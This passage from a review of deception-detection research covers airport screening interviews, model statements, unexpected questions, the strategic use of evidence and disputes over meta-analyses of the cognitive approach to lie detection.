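The most impressive result for this approach comes from *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015), which compared two ways of interviewing passengers before international flights. The standard method is to ask everyone the same questions and watch for suspicious signs, such as sweating or agitation. The alternative, called Controlled Cognitive Engagement, is a friendly conversation in which the agent tests whether passengers know what they ought to know.

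According to Ormerod and Dando's slides for a 2015 meeting at Northeastern University, the agent first chats with the passenger to see how he normally behaves, then asks open questions that commit him to an account of himself. The agent tests something in that account, watches for a change in behaviour, and repeats the cycle up to three times before deciding. If a passenger says he teaches at a school in Leeds, for example, the agent might ask how he gets there from the station. A real teacher has made the journey hundreds of times, but a liar will find the question hard to avoid because he knows he ought to have an answer.

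Over eight months, 204 people with an incentive to get through security undetected gave agents false answers, at a rate of about one for every thousand genuine passengers. Agents using the new method caught 66% of them, while agents looking for suspicious signs caught fewer than 5%. Part of the reason may be that the new method gets passengers to say more, which gives agents a story they can test. In *Aviation security by consent*, Dando and Ormerod (2020) analysed interviews with 120 genuine passengers. The standard interviews contained 27 questions on average and drew only 26 words from the passenger, while the new ones contained ten questions and drew 203 words in about three minutes.

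This was a randomised, double-blind trial in working airports, which makes it much more rigorous than most research on lying. But the 66% is a detection rate, the share of liars caught, so it can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 54% or 76%. The method's practical value depends on how many honest passengers the agents also stop. With one liar per thousand passengers, even a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean stopping about 15 honest people for every liar caught.

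The trial also does not show how much of the improvement came from unexpected questions. The method combines six techniques, including rapport and open questions, and the standard method was so poor that almost any real conversation might have done better. Ormerod and Dando also have a commercial interest in the method, which a company markets for them. An independent trial comparing the full method with the same friendly conversation without the tests of knowledge would be very useful.

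### Asking for more than the liar prepared

Interviewers can also surprise a liar with how much they want to hear. People rarely tell all they remember, partly because ordinary conversation teaches them not to. Most people asked on Monday about their weekend give a sentence or two. In a police interview they know they should say more, but they don't know how much more.

A model statement shows suspects how much detail to give. It is a very detailed account of an unrelated subject, which the interviewer plays to the suspect before asking for his story again. Vrij and colleagues use a 734-word recording of a young man describing a day at a motor race. The account is genuine, because invented ones tend to sound invented, and the subject is unusual so that liars can't borrow details from it.

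The recording mostly failed to draw much more detail from truth tellers than from liars, as researchers had hoped it would. In the first two studies and six of the seven that followed, it increased the detail from both groups to a similar extent, because liars also hear how much the interviewer expects and supply it.

The kind of information may be more useful than the amount. Truth tellers add more complications than liars, meaning things that made the event harder than necessary, such as a museum that was closed or a friend who waited at the wrong entrance. They leave these out of a short account because the story makes sense without them. Liars prefer to keep things simple and seldom invent complications. Vrij and colleagues therefore recommend asking for the story once, playing the recording, asking again, and counting only new complications, so that a naturally talkative suspect gains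 no advantage.

In *Combining Verbal Veracity Assessment Techniques*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2021) tested the model statement recording as part of a longer interview with 94 people who had been on a mock secret mission. After a free account and the recording, the interviewer asked for the story in reverse order, then a sketch, and finally checkable details. Truth tellers reported more complications than liars at every stage, and the gap was wider after the whole interview than after the free account. The researchers had preregistered this prediction.

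That is encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from Vrij's own laboratory, as Vrij and colleagues acknowledge. Bogaard and colleagues' review includes one of the larger outside tests, a study of 385 people that concerned plans for the future. Liars gave slightly more detail than truth tellers, with or without a model statement.

### When surprise does not help

Parkhouse and Ormerod asked whether unexpected questions help the interviewer. Sixty students fetched coloured boxes from a remote building on campus. Another 60 read the same instructions, studied the same map and had five minutes to prepare a story about having done it. Ten doctoral students interviewed both groups, starting with five ordinary questions and ending with five that were either ordinary, about planning, or about space and time. Later, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the final five answers.

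| Final five questions | Interviewers' accuracy | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 48% | 52% |
| About planning | 50% | 58% |
| About space and time | 65% | 68% |

Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that the technique gives little help during an interview, because none of the interviewers' overall scores was significantly better than chance. That seems a little harsh on the questions about space and time. With those questions, interviewers recognised 55% of the liars, up from 20% with expected questions, and still recognised 75% of the truth tellers. Their combined accuracy of 65% is close to the readers' 68%, but it rests on only 40 judgments, too few to establish a benefit or rule one out. One of the questions also asked for an account of the task in reverse order, so the set did not test surprise alone.

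The result for planning questions is more clearly discouraging, and other results are discouraging too. In Bogaard and colleagues' experiment, some students prepared to install presentation software on a university computer, while others prepared to install a virus and claim it was the presentation software. A supposed member of the computer staff stopped them and asked what they intended to do, then how they had planned their presentation. The students found the planning questions less expected and harder than the questions about their intentions. Liars and truth tellers nevertheless gave equally plausible answers, and the liars' answers were, if anything, more detailed.

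Earlier findings on lying about plans were also mixed. In *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions*, Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues (2012) asked people about an upcoming trip, using three kinds of question that the researchers thought would be unexpected. According to Bogaard and colleagues, liars gave less detail than truth tellers about transport, but not about the planning or the main event of the trip.

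Even when unexpected questions produce a difference between liars and truth-tellers, observers may miss it. *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung* (Liu, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) found that willingness to answer unexpected questions helped separate lying children from honest ones. But adults who watched the children answer those questions were no better at spotting the liars than adults who watched them answer expected ones.

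Unexpected questions also lose their surprise over time. In *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics* (2018), which concerns people typing answers about a false identity, Monaro, Galante and colleagues warn that a question a suspect can prepare for is an expected question. Two experiments that Masip and colleagues discuss seem to show this. Researchers interviewed people three times in quick succession with the same "unexpected" questions, which were no longer unexpected by the second interview. Liars were as consistent as truth tellers.

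A fixed list of questions would have the same problem once it reached the internet. The airport method is better protected, because the agent makes up each test from what the passenger has just said. A liar who knows how the method works still has to guess which part of his story the agent will choose, so he can't simply memorise the answers. He can prepare more, though, and a spy with months to learn a false life story may prepare enough.

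### Too much to think about, or nothing to remember?

Vrij attributes this to cognitive load, arguing that a liar has to work hard to invent answers on the spot, while a truth teller finds expected and unexpected questions about equally easy. A simpler explanation is that the liar was not at the restaurant and has no memory of where the table was, so his answer is likely to be wrong however easily he invents it.

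Parkhouse and Ormerod's results count against the load explanation. On a seven-point scale, students who had faced unexpected questions rated their interviews about one point harder than students who had faced only expected ones (3.7 against 2.8). Liars found every kind of interview harder than truth tellers did, as expected, but unexpected questions raised both groups' ratings by the same amount. Self-ratings are a crude measure of load, though earlier studies found the same pattern.

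Missing content also explains which questions worked. The liars on the campus had read the instructions and studied the map, so they could describe a plan nearly as well as someone who had carried it out, but they had never seen the room with the boxes. In Bogaard and colleagues' experiment, the honest students had not yet made their presentations, so they had little more to remember than the liars did. Not knowing what had happened gave the liars away most clearly. In Masip and colleagues' study, judges who received a sheet of correct answers identified 99% of the suspects.

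Load probably plays some part. Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, gave 30 people five minutes to memorise a false identity and compared them with 30 people answering as themselves. The impostors were slower and made more errors on both expected and unexpected questions about who they were. They were also slower on control questions that they had to answer truthfully. They knew those answers as well as anyone, so missing content can't explain the delay, whereas the effort of switching between lies and truths can. (A machine-learning formula separated the groups with 98% accuracy, a figure that needs repeating with more than 60 people and better-prepared liars.)

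The results for the guilty volunteers in Masip's experiment fit poorly with a simple version of the content explanation. The volunteers had asked mainly about the central facts of their alibi, yet their answers fell short of the truth tellers' by as much on central questions as on peripheral ones. Hearing a fact once from an experimenter is evidently a poor substitute for having been there, and being timed probably made answering harder.

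An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying content and load independently. Lying pairs would claim to have had lunch together, as in the 2009 study. Half would first watch a film of a real lunch, showing the table and the wait for the food, and the other half would see only the menu. Nobody would know the questions in advance. Half of each group would have to answer immediately, while the rest could take ten minutes alone with pen and paper. Honest pairs would answer under the same two timing conditions.

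If load is the main cause, extra time should help all the liars, including those who saw only the menu. If missing content is the cause, the liars who saw only the menu should keep contradicting each other however long they take, and those who saw the film should agree even when rushed. The researchers would need to score pauses and contradictions separately, since load could easily produce the pauses while missing content produces the contradictions.

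When asked the false-identity questions, an impostor who knows his supposed date of birth can work out the matching star sign if he has time and knows the dates of the signs. But he can't work out a postcode from a street name, so he needs to have learned it or be able to look it up.

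## The view that liars are caught by evidence they do not know of

An impostor can look up a postcode, and the warehouse burglar can eat at the restaurant the week before to learn where the tables are, but neither can read the police file. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Maria Hartwig developed the strategic use of evidence at the University of Gothenburg to exploit this gap in a liar's knowledge. The interviewer asks questions first and reveals the evidence later. A guilty suspect who doesn't know about the evidence may deny something it shows to be true, a contradiction called a statement-evidence inconsistency.

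Many police officers instead present their evidence at the start. Interrogators typically did so in the observations of American interrogations that Hartwig (2005) cites in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, and some police manuals recommend it. But a thief who learns at the start that a witness saw him in a shop knows that his story has to put him there, and he can invent an innocent reason for going. His account will then fit the evidence as well as an honest one would, and the interviewer will again have to judge him by his manner. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* adds that interviewers who try to overwhelm people with evidence early on often get unreliable statements.

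### Why liars deny what they could admit

Guilty and innocent suspects both want the interviewer to believe them, but only the guilty have facts to hide. A guilty suspect can leave those facts out when answering an open question. If the interviewer asks about them directly, he has to admit or deny them, and in Hartwig's experiments guilty suspects tended to deny them.

Innocent suspects tend to volunteer the same facts. Hartwig asked 82 mock suspects how they had tried to appear truthful. About 61% of the liars had planned a strategy before the interview, compared with 38% of the truth tellers, whose most common approach was to tell it as it happened. Most truth tellers (83%) thought they had convinced the interviewer, and many explained that their innocence showed. Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Interrogation*, a guide that Granhag and Hartwig helped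 to write, connect this confidence with two common beliefs. People tend to think that the world is fair, and they overestimate how well others can see their thoughts and feelings. Observers who score 54% can't see innocence, but innocent people talk freely because they believe it shows.

The guide also explains that what a suspect says depends on how much he thinks the interviewer knows. A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance, as the suspect sees it, that the interviewer can disprove a denial. Let *C* be the damage to him if that happens, and *A* the damage from admitting the fact. He does better to deny it when

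p × C < A

If a disproved denial would hurt a guilty suspect four times as much as an admission, he should deny the fact whenever he puts the chance that the interviewer has evidence of it below one in four. An interviewer who mentions no evidence keeps the suspect's estimate low. An innocent suspect usually thinks that admitting the fact will not hurt him, so he has no reason to deny it, whatever the interviewer may know.

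### One interview, two suspects

Suppose someone steals a wallet from a briefcase in a bookshop. A witness saw a man in the shop that afternoon, and the police have found his fingerprints on the briefcase. The case resembles the Gothenburg experiments, in which the innocent volunteers also had a reason to touch the briefcase.

The interviewer first works out what the evidence proves. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues advise using evidence that suggests wrongdoing without proving it, because an interviewer with conclusive proof doesn't need the method. The fingerprints prove only that the man touched the briefcase. He might have touched it while stealing the wallet, but he might also have moved it out of his way, carried it for its owner, or once owned it. The interviewer lists the innocent explanations because a thief will give one of them as soon as he hears about the fingerprints.

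The interviewer first asks the suspect to describe his afternoon in as much detail as possible. An innocent man might say that he went to the bookshop for a birthday present and moved somebody's briefcase to reach a low shelf, or he might leave out the briefcase because it seems too dull to mention. A thief might say that he walked around town and went home.

The interviewer then asks increasingly specific questions without revealing the evidence. In Hartwig's example, a witness has seen a suspect's car near the scene of a crime, and the interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether he used it that day and where he drove it. In the bookshop case, the interviewer might ask which shops the man visited, whether he handled anything that belonged to someone else, and whether he has owned or carried a briefcase recently. These questions give an innocent man who forgot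 the briefcase a chance to mention it. A thief has to accept or reject each innocent explanation before he knows he will need one. If he says he went into no shops and hasn't touched a briefcase in years, he has ruled them all out.

Only now does the interviewer reveal the evidence, and even then in steps. Granhag and colleagues designed a grid called the Evidence Framing Matrix to help interviewers plan them. It sorts the ways of presenting a piece of evidence by how strong the source sounds and how specific the claim is. For the fingerprints, it might look like this:

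| | General claim | Specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak source** | "We have information that you were in the town centre." | "We have information that you touched a briefcase in the bookshop." |
| **Strong source** | "Your fingerprints place you in the town centre." | "We found your fingerprints on the briefcase in the bookshop." |

The interviewer starts with the general claim from a weak source and ends with the specific claim from a strong one. The thief can agree that he was in the town centre, since he has already said so. When he hears about the bookshop, he may say he now remembers looking in for a minute, and when he hears about the fingerprints, he may suggest that he moved a briefcase to reach a shelf. Each new version fits what he has just heard but contradicts what he said before. The innocent man may have given the same explanation about the shelf, but before he heard about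 the fingerprints.

Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues tell interviewers to ask about any contradiction without accusing the suspect, because honest people also forget and mix up the order of events. They also oppose lying about the evidence. An interviewer who invents a fingerprint would learn little from a denial, because an innocent suspect would deny it too.

Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013) tested the grid in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* on 195 people, some guilty of a mock theft and some innocent. Revealing the evidence late and in steps produced strong differences between the guilty and the innocent, especially in how often they contradicted the evidence. A simpler version of the method produced smaller differences.

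### What the timing of disclosure changes

The first experiment, reported in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2005), changed only the point at which interviewers revealed the evidence. Some of the 58 mock suspects had stolen money from a briefcase in a shop. The others had visited the same shop and had to touch the briefcase for an innocent reason. The interviewers had a witness statement and fingerprints, which they revealed either at the start of the interview or at the end.

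When the suspects heard the evidence first, liars and truth tellers mentioned the incriminating facts equally often and rarely contradicted them. When the evidence came last, liars left out and contradicted more of these facts. The 116 observers who watched the recordings were right 61.7% of the time after late disclosure and 42.9% after early disclosure.

The difference of almost 19 points makes late disclosure look better than it was, because the observers of early disclosure did worse than guessing. The observers of late disclosure scored 61.7%, only about eight points above the usual 54%, and they recognised more of the lies (68%) than of the truths (54%). Hartwig suggests that they noticed when a suspect contradicted the evidence but gave little credit to a suspect who agreed with it.

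### The 85% result

In the next experiment, the interviewers made the judgments themselves. Eighty-two police trainees each interviewed one of 82 mock suspects, about half of whom had committed a mock theft. All the trainees read a short case file beforehand. Half had also taken a training session of about three hours, in which they practised finding the incriminating facts in a case file, planning questions about them and withholding the evidence until the end. The session did not cover how liars look or sound. The other trainees interviewed however they liked.

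| Interviewers | Lies judged correctly | Truths judged correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 86% | 85% | 85.4% |
| Untrained | 55% | 57% | 56.1% |

Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth tellers did not. Trained interviewers were more likely to judge that a suspect was lying the more he contradicted the evidence, but untrained interviewers showed no such tendency. The training therefore seems to have worked both by producing more contradictions and by getting interviewers to pay attention to them.

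These figures measure observer accuracy, so they can be compared with the 54% baseline. Each trainee judged only one suspect, a design Brennen and Magnussen recommend because people who judge a series of statements can learn what is normal for that experiment, which a detective with one suspect can't do.

The experiment's main weakness is its small size. Of the 41 trained interviewers, 35 (85.4%) were right, so the true rate for interviews like these could plausibly be between about 72% and 93%. Hartwig adds that the crime was simple, the suspects were students, and nobody checked whether the training still worked weeks later.

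Police experience does not seem to replace the training. In an earlier experiment, Hartwig let 30 criminal investigators, who had spent an average of almost 22 years in the police, question mock suspects however they liked. They scored 56.7%, almost the same as the untrained trainees.

In a later American study, 59 law enforcement officers each interviewed one mock suspect. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues report that the trained officers were right 65% of the time and the untrained ones 43%. One explanation for the lower accuracy in this study is that experienced officers already have their own way of interviewing and are harder to teach than novices. Both experiments suggest that the training adds more than 20 percentage points, but a police force that adopts the method has little reason to expect 85% accuracy.

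### Late, early or a little at a time

Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2020) pooled the experiments on timing in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones. They also contradicted it more when the interviewer revealed it late or gradually rather than early. The direction of these results is fairly secure, but Oleszkiewicz and Watson urge considerable caution about the size of some of the effects. They found signs that small studies were reporting larger effects, which may reflect publication bias.

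Brennen and Magnussen are sceptical of most verbal lie detection, but they call this by far the most promising method that relies on human judgment. In the two meta-analyses they cite, its effect is 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations, both large. They are more impressed by the kind of result the method produces. A shortage of detail is slight evidence of a lie, and no detective can say how much detail is enough. But a suspect who denies ever entering a shop where he left fingerprints has said something demonstrably false. Hartwig points out that a prosecutor can use such a contradiction in court, unlike most other cues to deception.

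Gradual disclosure carries a risk for innocent people. In an experiment with 86 students, the guilty ones picked up a package of supposed bomb materials on campus and the innocent ones picked up a book from the same room. An interviewer with nine pieces of evidence revealed them at the start, at the end or in three instalments. Guilty and innocent students differed most clearly when the evidence came at the end. The difference was smaller with instalments, mainly because the innocent students were less consistent with the evidence. The researchers had expected the guilty students to be more consistent. They suggest that innocent people grow wary once they realise there is evidence against them, and may start to distance themselves from the scene. In terms of the calculation above, admitting the truth now seems risky to them.

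The effect of timing in that experiment was not statistically significant, so the danger is a concern but has not been established. The meta-analysis can't resolve this either, because its comparisons involving gradual disclosure included only guilty suspects.

### Spending the evidence to get more

Catching a suspect in a contradiction doesn't tell the police where the wallet is. Granhag and the psychologist Timothy Luke developed the shift-of-strategy approach to get new information from suspects who are willing to talk but want to hide what they did. It grew out of attempts, such as *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions*, to extend the strategic use of evidence from detecting lies to obtaining admissions.

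The interviewer divides the events into what happened before the crime, what happened after it, and the crime itself, which is discussed last. For each part, the interviewer asks the suspect for a free account and tells him straight away when he contradicts the evidence. After this has happened a few times, the suspect should conclude that the interviewer knows a great deal and that holding back makes him look dishonest. By the time they reach the crime, the suspect should find it safer to admit facts than to deny them, even though the interviewer may know very little about that part.

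Late disclosure therefore uses a suspect's ignorance to keep him believing that the interviewer knows little, so that he denies too much. The shift-of-strategy approach instead reveals some of the evidence to make him overestimate what the interviewer knows and admit too much.

Nyström, Luke and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Shift-of-Strategy approach*, tested the approach with 300 people who carried out a mock crime online. Interviewers used the standard approach, a version that added a strategic summary of the suspect's statement, or direct questions that never confronted suspects with discrepancies. Suspects revealed moderately more new information than under direct questioning, by 0.49 standard deviations with the standard approach and 0.59 with the added summary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.49 means that a randomly chosen suspect from the standard group would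 reveal more than one from the direct group about 64% of the time. The summary had no measurable added benefit, and suspects who heard it rated the interview more negatively than those who faced direct questions.

The approach may be harder to teach than to demonstrate. In *Changing the Game* (Nyström, 2025), 31 novice interviewers received either basic training or basic training plus the shift-of-strategy approach, then questioned 125 mock suspects. The additional training helped interviewers obtain more facts they already knew, but not significantly more new ones. Interviewers who used more of the tactics did obtain more new information, though the tactics may have been easier to use with talkative suspects.

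Another of Nyström's experiments compared guilty and innocent people. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*, innocent participants shared just as much whether or not the interviewer presented evidence. That is reassuring after the experiment with the 86 students, but it measures only how much innocent people say, and they could say the same amount while contradicting more of the evidence.

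### When the suspect guesses what the police know

A guilty suspect can protect himself by assuming that the police know everything they could know. The thief in the bookshop might volunteer that he went in, saw a briefcase and moved it to reach a shelf. He would lie only about the wallet. His statement would fit both the witness's account and the fingerprints, and the interviewer could not tell it from an innocent man's.

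Some people do lie in this way. *Do Suspects Use the Counter-Interrogation Strategies They Say They Use?* describes an experiment in which 299 people committed a mock crime and then tried to convince an interviewer of their innocence. The researchers identified fifteen strategies, including staying close to the truth and giving incriminating evidence a harmless explanation. An interviewer can also prompt this caution by accident. In the sample interview in *Scientific Interrogation*, the interviewer begins by telling the suspect that there was criminal activity at a liquor store and later asks whether he was near it at about seven in the evening. A guilty suspect could reasonably guess from that question that someone or something had recorded him there.

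Warning suspects makes them more careful, but perhaps not careful enough to avoid being caught. In *How Awareness of Possible Evidence Induces Forthcoming Counter‐Interrogation Strategies*, 143 participants carried out either a simulated act of terrorism or a harmless task, and some learned before the interview that investigators might have collected evidence. This warning made suspects more forthcoming. In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015), researchers went further and told some suspects which tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Guilty suspects who knew the tactics were more forthcoming than those who didn't, but the difference was fairly small, and they still held back more than innocent suspects overall.

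Mock suspects had only a short time to absorb this advice and little to lose. A professional criminal with a good lawyer might do much better. But even if he applied the strategy perfectly, he would have to give up his alibi and confirm where he was and what he touched. If the police had no witness and no fingerprints, he would have placed himself at the scene needlessly. The interviewer could not catch him in a contradiction, but would gain facts that the police would otherwise have had to prove.

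### When the evidence is wrong

The method needs real evidence from a source other than the suspect, because otherwise the suspect has nothing to contradict. Brennen and Magnussen therefore consider the method unsuitable for screening airport passengers, about whom security staff usually know nothing in particular. Evidence that is both vague and from a weak source is also difficult to reveal in steps.

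Police evidence is also less reliable than laboratory evidence. In the experiment with the 86 students, nobody took fingerprints. The task required every student to touch the boxes, so the researchers could truthfully tell all of them that they had. In a real case, a witness may have seen someone else, or the clock on a camera may be an hour slow. An honest suspect will then contradict the evidence by telling the truth.

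Even a modest error rate in the evidence makes contradicting it a much weaker sign of guilt. Suppose that 80% of guilty suspects contradict the evidence, but only 10% of innocent suspects do so when it is accurate. Guilty suspects are then eight times as likely as innocent ones to contradict accurate evidence. If the evidence is wrong for one in five innocent suspects, and all of those suspects contradict it, the share of innocent suspects who contradict the evidence rises to 28%. Guilty suspects are then less than three times as likely as innocent ones to do so.

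Innocent suspects contradict accurate evidence too. In the experiment with the 86 students, scores ranged from 9 for complete agreement with the evidence to 27 for complete disagreement. The innocent students averaged about 14, well short of complete agreement, and the guilty ones about 19. Brennen and Magnussen recommend treating a contradiction as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof of guilt.

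Researchers have started to adapt the method to these conditions. *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, by Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues, combines laboratory findings with the experience of homicide and robbery investigators. In a related article, Madfors and Oleszkiewicz argue that interviewers should learn to disclose evidence in a way that also tests its reliability. This seems right, since a suspect's explanation may reveal a mistake in the evidence as easily as a lie.

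Sukumar and colleagues explain in *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* that legal researchers object to withholding the evidence at all. These researchers argue that it undermines the right to a fair trial, partly because a defence lawyer who doesn't know the evidence can't advise a suspect effectively. Psychologists can't easily answer this objection with better experiments, because the method works by keeping from the suspect what his lawyer would want to tell him.

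### What a better memory would not fix

Liars do seem to find these interviews hard. In the police-academy experiment, liars reported more mental effort than truth tellers when a trained interviewer questioned them, but not when an untrained one did. A supporter of the overload theory could argue that the hidden evidence works by giving a liar more to think about.

The comparison of early and late disclosure suggests that liars contradict the evidence because they don't know what it is. Liars who heard the evidence at the start contradicted it about as rarely as truth tellers did. They had the same kind of memory as the liars who heard it late and faced the same questions about the shop and the briefcase, but they knew what their stories had to fit. Early disclosure may also have made lying less tiring, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for mental effort.

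The calculation of when to deny a fact leads to the same conclusion. It assumes a suspect who weighs his options perfectly and never forgets anything he has said. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the police can disprove a denial, and a disproved denial would be four times as bad for him as an admission, he should deny the fact. If the police do have the evidence, he will have contradicted it without making any mistake in his reasoning. More time, a notebook or a larger working memory would not have told him what was in the file. The same is true of a language model whose interviewer holds a record it has not seen.

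A good memory can still help a liar make better guesses about the evidence against him. The bookshop thief might recall that he took off his gloves before opening the briefcase, and decide to admit that he touched it. But he would not know whether anyone had checked it for fingerprints.

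## The sceptical view of the accuracy gains

An interviewer who has no evidence to hold back can only judge what the suspect says. Supporters of the cognitive approach recommend adding cognitive load, asking unexpected questions, or encouraging the suspect to say more, for instance by playing them a model statement. Experiments on all three techniques have given mixed results, and psychologists disagree about how much they help on average.

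Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, pooled studies of all three techniques. Fourteen of the studies compared them directly with a standard interview.

| Interview | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 47% | 56% |
| Cognitive | 67% | 67% | 71% |

Accuracy rose by 20 points on lies and 10 on truths. Vrij and colleagues suggested that practitioners might find the approach useful.

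### A total larger than its parts

The total accuracy for cognitive interviews looks impossible, because anyone who is right about 67% of truths and 67% of lies is right 67% of the time, whatever the mix. The total for standard interviews has a milder version of the same problem. Accuracies of 57% for truths and 47% for lies combine to make 56% only if nine in ten statements are true, and researchers usually aim for about half.

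The three columns probably average different sets of results. A study that reports only its overall accuracy can count towards the total but not towards the other two columns. Suppose that ten of the 14 studies reported truths and lies separately and averaged 67% on each, while the other four reported only a total and averaged 81%. The pooled total would then be

(10 × 67 + 4 × 81) ÷ 14 = 71

The same arithmetic gives 56% for the standard interviews if the ten studies averaged 52%, midway between 57% and 47%, and the other four averaged 66%. This split is hypothetical, but it shows that the oddity need not affect the size of the gain. The midpoint of the truth and lie columns rises 15 points, from 52% to 67%, and the total also rises 15 points, from 56% to 71%. The 71% is less trustworthy, because it would depend heavily on a few studies with very high scores. A score of 81% would be remarkable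 for human judges, though the best formula in the restaurant study achieved about the same.

### Three objections and a reply

Levine and colleagues reanalysed the same data and published three criticisms online in September 2017. Vrij and colleagues answered them two months later in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017).

One criticism was that the pooled figures mixed observer accuracy with classification accuracy. When Levine and colleagues analysed the two separately, the cognitive approach had a much smaller advantage. The distinction matters because people cannot always match a formula's accuracy. Brennen and Magnussen describe an experiment in which a computer program read accounts of people's plans for the coming week and told true from false 69% of the time. When human judges could adjust or overrule the program, accuracy fell to chance.

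Vrij and colleagues replied that they had averaged some results for statistical reasons, and that averaging is not a statistical confound. That seems right, because mixing the accuracy of people and formulas would bias the comparison only if formulas had scored a larger share of the cognitive interviews than of the standard ones. But a detective can't tell from the combined average how often his own judgment will be right.

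Levine and colleagues also objected that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low. A technique can look effective because the interview it is compared with went badly, as happened with early disclosure of the evidence. Vrij and colleagues replied that whether the standard interviews look poor depends entirely on the benchmark, the statistical test and the type of meta-analysis.

This disagreement arises partly from mixing human judgements with formulas. A score of 56% is normal for human observers, who usually manage 54%, but it would be poor for formulas. Hartwig and Bond (2014) examined how well combinations of cues could predict lying, using 26,866 messages from 9,380 liars and truth tellers. Brennen and Magnussen cite this study as evidence that even combined cues cannot raise detection above 70%. That limit is still well above 56%, so the standard results look low if formulas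 produced many of them.

The remaining objection was that the most favourable findings came from the least reliable data. If observers are really right 60% of the time, a study with 40 judgments could easily report anything from 45% to 75%, and studies that scored high by luck would look like the best evidence. Vrij and colleagues pointed out that in Levine's own analysis, the link between unreliable data and high accuracy in the cognitive interviews was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). This is a fair answer to a confident claim, but it doesn't rule out a link. With only 14 results to compare, a true correlation of 0.4 would reach significance less than a third of the time.

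In their reply, Vrij and colleagues also maintained that both teams had reached the same conclusion, that the approach brings "a modest improvement". But a gain of fifteen points, which would take ordinary judges from 54% to 69%, is more than modest. If the improvement is modest, the figures from the original meta-analysis overstate it, as Levine complained.

### Counting only human judges

Mac Giolla and Luke (2021) avoided the mixing problem in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* They wanted to know whether the approach is useful in practice, so they examined the accuracy of people, not formulas.

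| Observers | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 56.4% to 63.5% |
| All, after correction for bias | 55.0% | 48.8% to 61.2% |
| Not told which cues to look for | 52.4% | 48.8% to 55.9% |
| Told which cues to look for | 75.8% | 71.5% to 79.9% |

The correction for publication bias estimates what the average would be if all the studies with disappointing results had been published. It lowered the cognitive approach's average by five points, to about one point above the usual 54%. The interval around the corrected figure includes 50%, so the approach may not help at all, but it also includes a gain of seven points.

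Corrections like this are rough because they typically rely on larger effects in small studies as a warning sign, and small studies can differ from big ones for innocent reasons, such as giving observers more careful instructions. Mac Giolla and Luke also found that results varied considerably between studies, which makes any single average hard to interpret. The corrected 55% is better read as a reason to doubt the 60% than as a precise replacement for it.

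Brennen and Magnussen also report Mac Giolla and Luke's results for truths and lies separately. Observers correctly classified 62% of truth tellers and 50% of liars. Bond and DePaulo's judges, who mostly watched people who were asked no special questions, recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. The two sets of studies differ in many ways, but on this rough comparison the cognitive approach raises accuracy by one percentage point for truths and three for lies.

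Adding cognitive load looks weaker than the approach as a whole. Vrij and Leal give the results for this technique alone, which were 58% on truths and 63% on lies in the 2017 meta-analysis. They also quote a total of 58.39% from Mac Giolla and Luke. (Brennen and Magnussen list exactly the same number as the upper end of the interval for lies, so one of these may be a copying slip.)

### What the informed observers knew

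Accuracy differed by 23 points between informed and uninformed observers, so the overall average of 60% describes neither group well. That average is about what one would get if a third of the evidence came from informed observers and the rest from uninformed ones.

Uninformed observers, who don't know what to look for, score about the same whether they watch the modified interviews or ordinary ones, so changing the interview does not help them. This is a problem for the simplest version of the cognitive approach, in which a liar under pressure becomes obviously suspicious. It also fits badly with Vrij and Leal's report that plausibility is often the strongest sign of truthfulness in their research. They note that laypeople already rely on plausibility, so uninformed observers ought to benefit from it. Perhaps untrained observers and the researchers' coders have different ideas of what makes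 a story plausible.

The 75.8% score of informed observers is harder to explain. They watched a cognitive interview and were also told how to judge it, and those instructions might have helped with a standard interview too. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving instructions to half of the observers of each kind of interview. If informed observers scored 70% on standard interviews and 76% on cognitive ones, the cognitive interview would be adding only six points.

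The instructions given to observers may also inflate their accuracy. If researchers choose cues because those cues separated the liars from the truth tellers in the same interviews, the observers' scores will be too high, just as a formula's scores are when it is tested on the data used to build it. The cut-off scores in Masip's study had this weakness.

Observers who judge a series of interviews have another advantage, because they can learn what is normal for that experiment. Brennen and Magnussen propose reanalysing existing training studies using only each observer's first verdict, which would remove this advantage. They expect accuracy might then be lower.

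Even if well-chosen cues accounted for 12 points of the 75.8%, the average Kleinberg and colleagues found for formulas, the informed observers' true accuracy would be about 64%, which is still better than 54%. Some individual successes also deserve a follow-up. Brennen and Magnussen describe a study in which experienced American police officers had eight hours of training in Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception, a method in which interviewers ask people to report events in different orders and from different perspectives. The officers learned how to interpret the details in the resulting statements, and their accuracy rose from barely above chance to around 90%. However, one laboratory has produced much of the evidence for this method, and nobody knows how long the effects of the training last or whether it works in live interviews.

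Mac Giolla and Luke call the result for informed observers promising and remain optimistic about future research. Brennen and Magnussen conclude from the same numbers that the approach is not ready for practical use. These views are compatible, but police forces need to act on Brennen and Magnussen's conclusion.

### A hypothesis that is hard to test

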